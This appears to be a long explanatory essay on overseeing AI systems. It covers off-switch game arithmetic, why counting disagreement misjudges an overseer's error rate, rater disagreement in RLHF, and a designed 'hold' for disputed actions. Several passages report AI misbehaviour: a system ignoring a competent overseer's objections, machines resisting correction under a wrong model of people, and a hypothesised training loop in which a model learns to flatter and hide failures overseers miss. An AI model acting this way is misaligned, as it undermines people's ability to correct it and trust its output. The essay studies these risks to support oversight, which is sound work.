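Waiting is worth 8 with a perfect overseer, 6.8 with one who errs one time in ten, and 2 with one who flips a coin. It is better than acting at once as long as the overseer errs less than one third of the time.

The threshold is the same after the overseer objects. If e is 10%, an objection raises the chance that the action is bad from 20% to 69%, and the system should stop. If e is 40%, the chance rises only to 27%, and going ahead is still worth 1.8 on average. So a system that estimates e at more than one third will go ahead despite an objection, which is the better choice if its figures are right.

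Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version for a robot whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

advantage of waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here r measures how strongly the person's choice responds to the action's real value, and c is the chance that the person overturns the robot's best guess. Waiting is worth more when the robot is less certain and when r is higher. If the person's choices had nothing to do with the action's value, r would be zero and a veto would give the robot no information about that value.

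Later work identifies other difficulties. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a robot too unsure of what a person wants will ask so often that it is of little use. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites research by Carey in which a wrong assumption about a person's rationality or values could lead a machine to resist correction, even in a framework designed to prevent that.

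A machine may also have good reason not to ask a person who never makes mistakes. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) describe an assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant knows whether the code was written for the old or the new version of the operating system, but only the user knows which version is installed. Old code does little harm on a new system, while new code can crash an old one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. When either side can tell the other everything it knows, whichever side is then better informed can safely decide alone. A system that shows the overseer what it has found therefore has less reason to bypass them, although Garber and colleagues prove that limited communication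 can sometimes make a machine defer less.

Another approach is to make the machine obey regardless of what it estimates about the person. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes goals that guarantee an agent will accept correction in a version of the game. The goals have a strict order of priority and, as *The Oversight Game* (2025) explains, don't require the machine to be uncertain about what people want. The practical equivalent for an overseer is a rule that their objection stops the action whatever their fitness score.

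### Why disagreement is a bad measure of error

The arithmetic is only as good as the estimate of e, and the cheapest way to estimate e is to count how often the overseer disagrees with the system. If b is the share of proposed actions that are really bad, this gives

estimated error rate = b(1 − e) + (1 − b)e

The first term consists entirely of bad actions that the overseer correctly stopped. Every true catch counts as an error.

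The table shows what happens to a perfect overseer, who stops every bad action and no good ones. The assumed share of bad actions stays at 20%, and the system goes ahead whenever its estimate of e is above one third.

| Actions that are really bad | Estimated error rate of a perfect overseer | System's response to an objection | Real value of acting without the overseer | Real value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
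| 20% | 20% | Stops | 4 | 8 |
| 30% | 30% | Stops | 1 | 7 |
| 40% | 40% | Goes ahead | −2 | 6 |
| 50% | 50% | Goes ahead | −5 | 5 |

As the system gets worse, its overseer appears less competent. The system starts ignoring the overseer's objections at about the point where its actions do more harm than good.

Correcting for the system's estimate that 20% of its actions are bad does not solve the problem. The overseer's estimated error rate becomes (d − 0.2) / 0.6, where d is the share of actions the overseer disagrees with. If half the actions are really bad, a perfect overseer still gets an estimated error rate of 50%, because the formula counts the system's unexpected mistakes as the overseer's errors.

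A bad score can also become permanent, because an overseer whom the software has stopped consulting cannot improve it, however well rested they are. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers cannot detect when the expert recovers, and suggest deferring occasionally to check.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) recommends the opposite response to frequent disagreement, which is for the robot to doubt its own model. When people make mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of what they want does better than one that follows every order. But a robot whose model leaves out something people care about obeys too little, and can do worse than a blindly obedient one. A sepsis system with no record of dialysis, for instance, couldn't explain why a nurse refuses to give fluids. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeys the first ten orders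 regardless and checks how many of them its model can explain. Unless the model explains nearly all of them, the robot treats it as faulty and goes on obeying.

Most workplace software has no such check. It is safer to estimate e only from cases where someone else has established the truth, through planted errors, blind audits or later outcomes.

### Tired people do make mistakes

There is a strong case for some monitoring. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 83% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. More of their later alarms were false, so an objection from one of them was weaker evidence than it had been earlier. Even among people labelling simple photographs, Mou and colleagues found nine who passed the official attention checks but lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second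 halves of a session.

Declines of this size can matter. The radiologists whose correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% missed 34% of cases instead of 22%. If those figures were the overseer's error rates in the worked example, waiting would be worth 5.4 with a fresh overseer and 3.9 with a tired one, compared with 4 for acting at once. An employer who ignores fatigue will let through some mistakes that a rota or a second reader would have prevented.

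However, wrongly ignoring an overseer does more harm than wrongly waiting for one. In that example, waiting for the tired overseer loses less than 0.1 per action compared with going ahead, while ignoring the fresh one loses 1.4. Ignoring a perfect overseer when 40% of the actions are bad loses 8.

Workplaces can also ask someone else, an option the game leaves out. If a rested colleague errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 6.8, so fetching that colleague is better than acting at once unless doing so reduces that value by more than 2.8. A low fitness score is therefore usually a good reason to bring in another person rather than to proceed without one. The exception is an emergency, such as an imminent collision, in which no colleague could arrive in time.

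### What the score may and may not do

Software should never treat hesitation alone as a sign of impairment. The simplest safeguard is to base the score on routine work and exclude objections, overrides and time spent on disputed items. An auditor can test this safeguard by checking when control shifts away from the overseer. If, for example, a shift follows within ten minutes of 12% of objections but occurs in only 3% of other ten-minute periods, the objections may be affecting the score. Hard cases might also be causing both the objections and the shifts, so the auditor should make the comparison with equally hard cases where the overseer agreed with the system.

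Before a handover, the screen should show the overseer which task is moving, what triggered the move and how to keep the task. Longo suggests telling operators their current role, with a message such as "you are now acting as gatekeeper". An item with an open objection should stay with the overseer or go to another person. It should never go to the system whose output is in dispute, because that would settle the objection in the system's favour without anyone looking at it.

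An overseer should also be able to see the score and contest it immediately. This matters most for people who differ from the volunteers whose data trained the model, such as someone who looks away from the screen to concentrate. But an impaired person may sincerely insist that they are fine, so contesting a score should bring a second person to the desk instead of automatically restoring control. The organisation can then count how often the second person agrees with the overseer. If that happens half the time, the software is not much use. Comparing people's signals with their own usual ones would reduce scoring mistakes, but it would require storing more data about each person's body.

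The remaining limit is on reusthe scores for other purposes. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use records of an expert's correctness to monitor individual workers. They would use the records only to decide who handles a case, and would let experts override the system. A written promise is weak protection if managers can open the file. Software that deletes individual scores at the end of each shift and keeps only team totals is safer, and the totals are enough to show that errors rise after the fourth hour. Investigators may want the individual data after an accident, so an employer could give an independent body sole access to it for a few weeks. A score alone should never lead to discipline.

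### Two European bans and their gaps

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as faces, voices and heart rates. The Act's recitals do not count physical states such as pain or fatigue as emotions, and they give the example of systems that detect fatigue in pilots and drivers to prevent accidents. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines interpret the medical and safety exception narrowly and exclude, for example, general monitoring of stress at work.

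The Platform Work Directive of 2024 has a broader ban but covers fewer people. It bars digital labour platforms, such as delivery apps and websites that hand out small online tasks, from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data, biometric or not, on a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban has no exception for safety. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

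| What the software infers | AI Act's emotion ban | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Anger, from a reviewer's voice | Banned, unless for medical or safety reasons | Banned on platforms |
| Fatigue, from eye movements | Not covered | Unclear, since mental fatigue may count as a psychological state |
| Frustration, from review times and overrides | Probably not covered, because the data are not biometric | Banned on platforms |

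A person who checks AI outputs for an online task platform may therefore have more protection from such scoring than a nurse or an insurance reviewer with a permanent job. Neither of the two bans stops a hospital from estimating a nurse's fatigue from how long she takes to accept an alert. However, the AI Act treats software that evaluates workers' performance or behaviour as high-risk, which imposes duties on the supplier and the employer, and data protection law also applies.

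## Keeping raters' disagreement in the data that trains AI

Software that scores overseers can treat disagreement as error, and so can the process that trains an AI system. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid raters compare or score a model's answers and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Raters are overseers too, because they check outputs and their ratings change what the system does next. But their doubts can affect training only if the rating form lets raters record them and the developer keeps them in the data.

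### How rating rules remove doubt

When a form asks which of two answers is better and has no "I can't tell" option, a rater who is unsure has to record a preference anyway. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that survey results shift dramatically when researchers add an "I don't know" option. Some of the preferences recorded on a forced-choice form are therefore ones the raters don't hold.

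Time limits have a similar effect. Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* reported that contractors who rated Google's chatbot Bard in 2023 sometimes had only minutes per answer. Their guidelines from Google included the line "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One example in the training documents concerned doses of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a later survey of 160 American data workers, found that more than half of those given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work, and that 87% regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for. A union helped run the survey, and its respondents may be unhappier than most data workers.

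In December 2024, TechCrunch reported a change in the rules for people rating Gemini, Bard's successor. The raters worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company, and had been allowed to skip questions far outside their expertise, such as one about cardiology. The new guidelines said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge," according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Raters were told to judge the parts they understood. Someone without medical training can judge whether an answer about the heart is clear, but the rating is misleading if it is recorded as a judgment of the whole answer. Android Authority reported Google's reply that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" and help it measure its systems in aggregate. The episode therefore shows that a company removed one way for raters to express doubt,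 but it doesn't show that uninformed ratings trained Gemini.

Quality control can also remove the raters who disagree, not just their labels. Companies often test raters on items with a reference answer and drop those who depart from it too often. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI chose raters partly by how well they agreed with its own researchers. This screens out careless raters, but also careful ones who judge differently.

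Others now do much of this work. In 2025 GlobalLogic cut more than 200 raters, and Tom's Hardware reports that its "super rater" programme had required a master's degree or a doctorate. According to HR Grapevine (2025), internal documents suggest that the company is building an AI system to do the rating. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI models. One of them, Mercor, says about 30,000 professionals work through it each week. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a project in which several hundred people spent hours on each task, writing questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging an answer.

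Expert criteria reduce guesswork, but whoever writes them decides in advance what counts as good. If two lawyers would disagree about that, their disagreement may disappear before any rating begins. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to show that ordinary reviewing also continues, with people still reading ChatGPT conversations to improve OpenAI's models.

### Six raters against four

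Suppose ten raters judge an answer that tells someone on lisinopril to take ibuprofen for a sore back. Six call it safe because an occasional tablet rarely does harm. Four call it unsafe because the combination can damage the kidneys, especially in older people and those who also take a diuretic.

A model that learns from such labels adjusts q, its estimate that the answer is safe, to make this quantity as small as possible:

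loss = −[y × ln(q) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − q)]

Here y is the label. With a majority label, y is 1 and the loss keeps falling as q approaches 100%, whereas with a label of 0.6 the loss is lowest when q is 60%. Training on the ten votes separately leads to the same 60%, so a developer can keep the disagreement by not merging the votes.

| Label | What the model learns | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
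| "Safe", by majority | The answer is almost certainly safe, as if all ten had agreed | The four objections |
| 0.6 | About 60% of raters would call it safe | The reasons for the split |
| "Needs review", stored with votes and reasons | People disagree about answers like this one | A verdict, until someone reviews it |

If the software releases any answer it rates at least 90% safe, it will release this one if its model was trained on the majority label, but not if the model was trained on the 0.6 label. But 60% is the share of raters who approve, which may differ greatly from the chance that the answer is safe. If the four objectors are pharmacists, they are probably right. A reviewer who reads their reasons could add a warning about kidneys and diuretics, and all ten raters might accept the new answer.

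Majority labels also depend on who happens to be on the panel. If 60% of all possible raters would call the answer safe, a majority of a randomly chosen panel of three will call it unsafe 35% of the time.

Review costs money, so it needs a threshold. A rule that sends an answer to review when at least three of ten raters disagree with the majority would catch 82% of the answers on which raters in general divide 60 to 40, and 7% of those on which they divide 90 to 10. Alternatively, the reward model can learn to predict the spread of ratings as well as their average, a method that *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) develops.

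### Is disagreement noise or information?

Researchers who treat disagreement mainly as noise can cite how common it is. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of the 321,600 samples (39%) in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences, as probably mislabelled. It argues that reward models memorise such errors. But it also notes that raters disagree most about complex and ambiguous questions. These are the questions on which careful people are most likely to differ for good reasons.

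The best evidence that disagreement carries information comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to gender-related questions, and the raters disagreed on 85% of the answers. The researchers then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, using five methods to handle the disagreement.

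| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating worked about 53% better than majority voting. Some of the gap may come from the amount of data, since requiring full agreement left only about one answer in seven. But averaging, like majority voting, leaves one rating per answer, and it did nearly as well as keeping every rating, so the amount of data probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A five-point scale also worked 22% better than a yes-or-no scale that dropped neutral ratings.

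These results show only that the models became less toxic according to another AI model. They don't show that the models match what people think. If the outvoted raters were mostly those who saw toxicity, keeping their votes would lower the toxicity score even if those raters were oversensitive.

*Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) let raters accept more than one answer instead of forcing them to choose. Twenty Malaysians took part, and three of them judged each question, marking each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 85 of 107 questions (79%), a majority accepted at least two answers. A system that keeps only the winner would discard the other accepted answers. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

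The 79% is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if they had accepted that many at random, about 80% of the questions would have passed the same test. Their written reasons are better evidence, because some of the discarded answers reflected coherent local or practical points of view.

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether a rating expresses a preference at all, which both camps assume. One person in their data rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm rating in one wording and zero in another. They examined 44 cases where a rater had given an identical exchange clearly different scores, and judged that in 57% of them the rater had no real opinion. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the figure does not apply to ratings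 in general.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) described training models to reproduce the spread of human views as one possible goal, but *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) still finds few papers that attempt it.

### Telling carelessness from reasoned disagreement

Keeping every vote also keeps the worthless ones. If six raters know that an answer is unsafe and four click at random, the most likely result is eight votes to two, and the two random votes look like a thoughtful minority. Some raters also have AI do their work. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several of the thousands of contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models lost their jobs for this. Checking how often raters agree with a reference answer might not catch them, because a chatbot may agree with it more often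 than an honest expert does.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from one dataset, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of the questions. Inconsistent raters tended to see less harm. This may be partly mechanical, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The researchers leave open whether removing these raters produces a better reward model.

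Even so, consistency is a fairer test than agreement with the majority, because a rater can disagree with the majority and still be consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items, rewording them and changing the order of the answers. The table adds two more checks.

| Check | Points to carelessness | Points to reasoned disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the item weeks later | The verdict changes with no explanation | The verdict stays the same |
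| Reword it or swap the order | The verdict follows the wording or position | The verdict follows the meaning |
| Include items with an undisputed answer | The rater often gets them wrong | The rater gets them right and dissents elsewhere |
| Ask for a short reason | The reason would fit any answer | The reason names something in this answer |

The undisputed items work like planted errors. Disputed items have to be left out of that check, or it becomes a test of conformity. None of these checks will reveal that two raters understand an instruction differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean comforting, and both may be consistent. Interviewing the raters would reveal the difference, and clearer instructions would fix it.

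Repeated items can also penalise honest hesitation. A rater who can't decide about the ibuprofen answer, and has no way to say so, may call it safe in March and unsafe in April. A filter would then remove that rater as careless, although the form caused the inconsistency. The form should let raters say that they are unsure and why: the subject is outside their knowledge, both answers are acceptable, or they need more time. Raters should earn as much for an unsure response as for a verdict. Some will choose "unsure" to avoid work, but a manager can notice this because they will also choose it on undisputed items.

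### From tired approval to training

Losing overseers' doubts could also cause more doubts to be lost. Mitchell and colleagues describe a "potential" loop in which training counts tired approvals as successes, so the system learns to produce output that is easier to approve. A model might also learn which failures people tend to notice and hide the rest. The loop could occur even if the developer doesn't want overseers to be tired.

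More ratings would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose rested raters prefer a confident but wrong answer 45% of the time, tired raters prefer it 70% of the time, and tired raters supply 30% of the ratings. Then

0.7 × 45% + 0.3 × 70% = 52.5%

The wrong answer now wins, and a million more ratings under the same conditions would only measure the 52.5% more precisely. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose this as a hypothesis about strained raters in general. It is hard to test because preference datasets rarely record workload, breaks or time on task.

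Direct evidence supports parts of the loop. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, because the update had made it too flattering. The company later said that a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. In a 2024 experiment, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers. RLHF had made the model no better at the tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often than before. Neither case involved tired overseers approving an agent's actions, so the complete loop remains a hypothesis. The loop is less of a threat where a developer can reward something other than approval, such as whether code passes its tests.

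Mitchell and colleagues say that developers should train on approvals only after checking them against independent measures of oversight quality. A developer could use blind audits to compare approvals from the first and last hours of a shift. If late approvals are wrong more often, the developer can give them less weight or leave them out. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer shows signs of fatigue. A developer who finds that pattern should stop training on those approvals until the cause is known.

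## Building a pause into the work

A developer who keeps raters' doubts in the training data may get a better system next year, but an overseer who doubts an action that is about to happen needs to stop it now, before knowing whether the doubt is right. With a hold, the action waits until someone settles the doubt, and it never goes ahead just because time has run out.

### Five steps from doubt to answer

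1. The overseer signals doubt in one step, such as pressing a button, without giving a reason.
2. The software holds the disputed action and anything else that would have the same effect. Undisputed work continues.
3. A second reader, whom the rota names in advance, examines the case without knowing what the overseer thought of it.
4. The overseer gets an answer within a set time. If the second reader misses the deadline, the case goes to someone more senior and the action keeps waiting.
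5. Whoever decides records the decision and the reasons, and the overseer can read the entry.

Nobody has tested all five steps together on people who supervise AI. The case for them comes from factories, cockpits, hospitals and a nuclear regulator, and from a few experiments on how people review AI output.

### Stopping first and explaining later

On a Toyota assembly line, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord or presses a button to call a team leader. The line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station, then stops unless the problem has been dealt with. Workers can therefore pull the cord before they are sure. With a veto window, the action would go ahead even if nobody had dealt with the problem in time.

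In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), people objected less often when objecting took more effort. The researchers asked 2,784 people in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to type in the right figure whenever they called one wrong. This group let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

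So the typing seems to have made people want more evidence before they objected, without making them much better or worse at spotting errors. That may be acceptable when a needless objection does as much harm as a missed error. When missed errors do far more harm, as with drug doses, any form should come after the hold has started. Paying for accuracy may not offset the effect of a tedious form, since a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

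Oil and construction companies often give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that seems unsafe. Workers on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had this right in April 2010, when a pressure test on the well gave readings that did not make sense. The crew settled on a mistaken explanation and carried on until the well blew out and 11 people died. They could have objected, but they had not decided that anything was wrong. Workers should be able to press a button to register doubt before they reach that conclusion.

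### Two challenges, then someone else decides

Aviation has a rule for when a colleague doesn't answer, and KevinMD (2013), a medical blog, quotes the US Army's version. If the pilot at the controls lets the aircraft get into an unsafe position, the other pilot asks about it, asks again if there is no reply, and takes the controls after a second silence. Nobody has to prove who is right, because two silences are reason enough to think that the first pilot is confused or overloaded.

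Hospitals have adapted this two-challenge rule, but a nurse can't take over an operation from a surgeon. *Intraoperative Tension Pneumothorax in a Trauma Patient*, a training exercise for anaesthetists, recommends a version in which the person with the concern states it twice and makes sure the other person has heard. If that fails, they use stronger phrases such as "This is a safety issue", and then go up the chain of command.

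The Army's rule does not apply when a colleague answers a challenge but carries on anyway. It would not have helped Adam Hart, because the charge nurse answered him by repeating the order. The hospital version would have sent him to find a doctor while the patient waited. An AI system replies to every challenge immediately, so a rule that depends on silence would never take effect. In AI-managed work, a second challenge should pass the decision to another person whether or not the system has replied.

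Evidence that the rule changes behaviour is mixed. In 2009 Pian-Smith and colleagues taught anaesthetists to use it, and the anaesthetists then challenged colleagues more in simulated operations. According to *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions*, the researchers had expected much higher scores, because they had told participants they would have chances to speak up. Raemer's later trial of a similar workshop found no significant change. In both studies, participants were less likely to challenge the circulating nurse, who does not usually outrank an anaesthetist, so fear of seniors cannot be the only obstacle.

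### A second reader with a fresh view

A hold has to reach a particular person. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (2013) lists the expectation that somebody else will act as one reason people keep quiet. An alert sent to a whole team encourages the same expectation, so the rota should name one second reader and a deputy for each period.

The second reader should form a view before hearing the first reader's. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own, and a colleague's opinion probably has a similar effect. The first reader should still share facts at once. For example, a nurse who has seen a dialysis catheter should tell the second reader immediately, but wait to share a conclusion about the dose.

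A second reader who receives only held cases will know that a colleague doubted every one of them. Mixing in an ordinary case for each held one would hide which cases the colleague doubted, but it would also double the reader's work. An insurance office whose files can wait an hour might accept the extra work, but an emergency department shouldn't.

Who is on the rota also matters. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with less favourable attitudes to AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. If a manager picks only the system's keenest supporters as second readers, more errors will probably get through.

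Once the second reader has recorded a view, the two compare views. If they disagree, the action stays on hold until someone with authority over the case has heard from both.

### A slower channel for disagreement with a rule

A nurse may doubt that one patient should get the full dose of fluid, or may think the alert's protocol is wrong for dialysis patients in general. A hold deals with the single patient, but changing the protocol takes a longer argument. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes a similar distinction. It says staff can file a "non-concurrence" about a document still in draft and a "differing professional opinion" about a position the agency has already established. Under NRC rules, both employees and contractors can file differing opinions on technical, legal and policy questions.

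Few employees file differing opinions. NRC (2014) counted 28 since 2004, or two to three a year at an agency with more than 3,000 employees. The agency had issued decisions on 24 of them, although that number does not show how many changed anything. The agency was encouraged that only 15% of employees would be unwilling to use the process, but that is about 450 people, roughly 16 times the number of opinions filed in a decade.

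*Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program*, an inspector general's audit from 2000, found that cases could go on for years and that staff strongly believed filing a differing view or opinion would harm their careers. Two years later, a review panel recommended a maximum of 120 days, an appeal, and recognition for people who file (NRC, 2002).

The fear outlasted these proposals. Utility Dive reported on an internal study that included a 2016 survey of people who had used the process. Every respondent felt that the agency had excluded them from work activities and passed them over for advancement. There may have been only a handful of respondents, since the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* estimates from public files that fewer than a dozen people submit a differing opinion each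 year. The survey was also voluntary, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. In June 2025, former commissioners and staff were still discussing how to improve the process, at a workshop that Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) describes.

An organisation that sets up such a channel should publish how many objections it receives, how long it takes to answer them and how many of them change a decision. A year or two later, it should also check what has happened to the careers of the people who objected.

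### When an AI speaks for the junior member

Software could raise objections for people who are afraid to do so themselves. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 96 Korean adults in 24 groups of four. In each group, three people were randomly assigned to be seniors and one to be a junior. The seniors were to decide whether the junior got a bonus. The groups had 20 minutes in a text chat to choose a new team leader, and another 20 to choose a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one.

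Every group did one task without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI only posted general counterarguments, phrased as questions, after every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this feature.

| Juniors' average rating, out of 7 | No AI | General counterarguments | Counterarguments plus the junior's own views |
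|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling of being marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall experience | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay was supposed to protect juniors, but they felt less safe with it than with no AI. Interviews suggest this was partly because seniors ignored the AI's messages. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one said. Unlike a general counterargument, which was nobody's opinion, a relayed message contained a junior's own idea, and the junior watched the group dismiss it. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's turn to post, and some felt that the AI had changed their meaning.

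General counterarguments worked better in that juniors felt less marginalised and more satisfied, although they didn't feel safer. The counterarguments did little to increase the juniors' influence, and about 80% of final decisions across the experiment matched the seniors' preferences. Only 12 juniors used each version of the AI, and they were strangers playing roles, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

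The groups were arguing with one another, not with an AI system's recommendation. Still, an overseer whose doubt sits unanswered in a queue may feel much like a junior whose message the seniors ignored. That is a reason to hide the overseer's opinion only until the second reader has recorded a view, and then to send the overseer a personal answer. Lee and colleagues similarly suggest that each member of a meeting reply briefly to a counterargument before the group votes.

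### Friction on the screen

A hold helps only an overseer who has a doubt, and some designers try to provoke doubt by slowing people down. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the advice immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

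When the AI's advice was wrong, people whom the design slowed down followed it to the wrong ingredient 48% of the time, compared with 64% for people who saw the advice immediately. The slowed group found the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, and the other group in 8%. But people without any AI found it in 49%, so friction restored less than half of the lost accuracy. The three kinds of friction did about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that recording one's own view first works better than the other two. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this step also leaves a record for later audits.

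Across all questions, the two groups found the right ingredient 57% and 56% of the time. This implies that the slower group did slightly worse when the AI was right, roughly 67% against 72%. That difference may be due to chance. If it is real, friction improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that errs once in 100 cases, friction is worthwhile only if a missed error does about 26 times as much harm as a needless correction. That is plausible for a drug dose but not for most routine emails.

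People also tended to like a design less, and trust the AI less, the better they did when its advice was wrong. Those who found the task difficult were better at spotting the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. The dislike was mild, since average ratings for the slower and faster designs hardly differed. Even so, an organisation that picks the design its staff prefer may end up with the one that lets more errors through.

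Making people answer questions about the AI's work is a less certain remedy. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks, three out of five of which contained a planted error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan, some had to imagine the step changing, some did both, and some did neither. No group did significantly better than the people who answered no questions. The paper's headline result is that the assumptions question worked best, but the group that answered it accepted significantly fewer faulty drafts only in comparison with the group that imagined changes. In a statistical model that adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question even appeared to make feedback less accurate.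 Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, although the combination had no clear benefit.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked what overseers need. In four workshops, 12 people with grading experience checked an AI's marks for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, or about 15 seconds per answer. Most began by regrading everything, which they found slow and frustrating. They asked for a clear role, insight into how the AI reached its marks, a meaningful contribution, and contact with colleagues and the AI. One participant looked for students the AI might wrongly fail and had a better experience than the rest of the group. Another mostly took marks away and felt bad about it.

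All four groups wanted to sort the answers into batches so they could concentrate on the important ones. Two left out the "accept" button for single answers and kept only a button to finish the task. This removes the habit of clicking "accept", but it also lets through answers that nobody has read. The design may suit grading, because a teacher can still correct a mark the next week, but it would be dangerous for irreversible actions. Faas and colleagues recorded what people wanted and did not measure whether these designs helped them catch more errors.

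### A sepsis alert, minute by minute

Suppose an alert flags sepsis in a 70-kilogram man who is on dialysis and has low blood pressure. The protocol calls for 2,100 millilitres of fluid. The nurse is not sure his lungs can cope with that much and presses the hold button.

The hold covers only the full volume of fluid. Antibiotics, blood tests and monitoring go ahead because nobody disputes them. Withholding all fluid could also harm him, so the hospital's doctors have agreed in advance on a safe interim action: 250 millilitres, followed by another look at the patient. (The volumes and times here are only illustrations, and a hospital's own clinicians would have to set them.)

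| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| At once | The nurse presses hold and tells the named physician about the dialysis. Antibiotics and the first 250 millilitres go ahead. |
| Within 5 minutes | The physician examines the man and records a volume, then hears the nurse's opinion. If they agree, the hold ends. |
| At 5 minutes, if they disagree or nobody has come | The software calls the senior emergency physician. |
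| At 10 minutes | The senior physician decides at the bedside. |
| Whenever his blood pressure drops further | The nurse calls the emergency team, who take over immediately. |

The staff may leave the question open for at most ten minutes. After that, a person has to choose, and the software neither starts the full volume nor cancels it. If the senior physician is late, interim care continues and the software calls the next doctor on the list.

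The earlier rule for when a pause is worthwhile helps set the limit. We cautiously assume that waiting for fluids is as harmful as waiting for antibiotics, although the New York sepsis study found no clear sign of this. A ten-minute hold then adds about 0.1 percentage points to the risk of death for a patient whose risk is 20%. If 11% of holds prove right, a ten-minute hold is worthwhile when the full dose would have raised the risk of death in those cases by more than about one percentage point. For a one-hour hold, the threshold is nearly six points. A patient in deep shock would need a shorter limit.

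The record can be a brief note, for example that the physician gave 500 millilitres and a drug to raise blood pressure because the man passes no urine and already had fluid in his lungs. The next day, someone adds how he did. If the log contains six such holds for dialysis patients in a month, the hospital has a reason to review the protocol, even if some proved unnecessary.

### How holds go wrong

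Most holds will be false alarms if the AI is good. If the checks become a bigger burden than the errors they prevent, the organisation can restrict the button to actions that could do serious harm, or make the check quicker.

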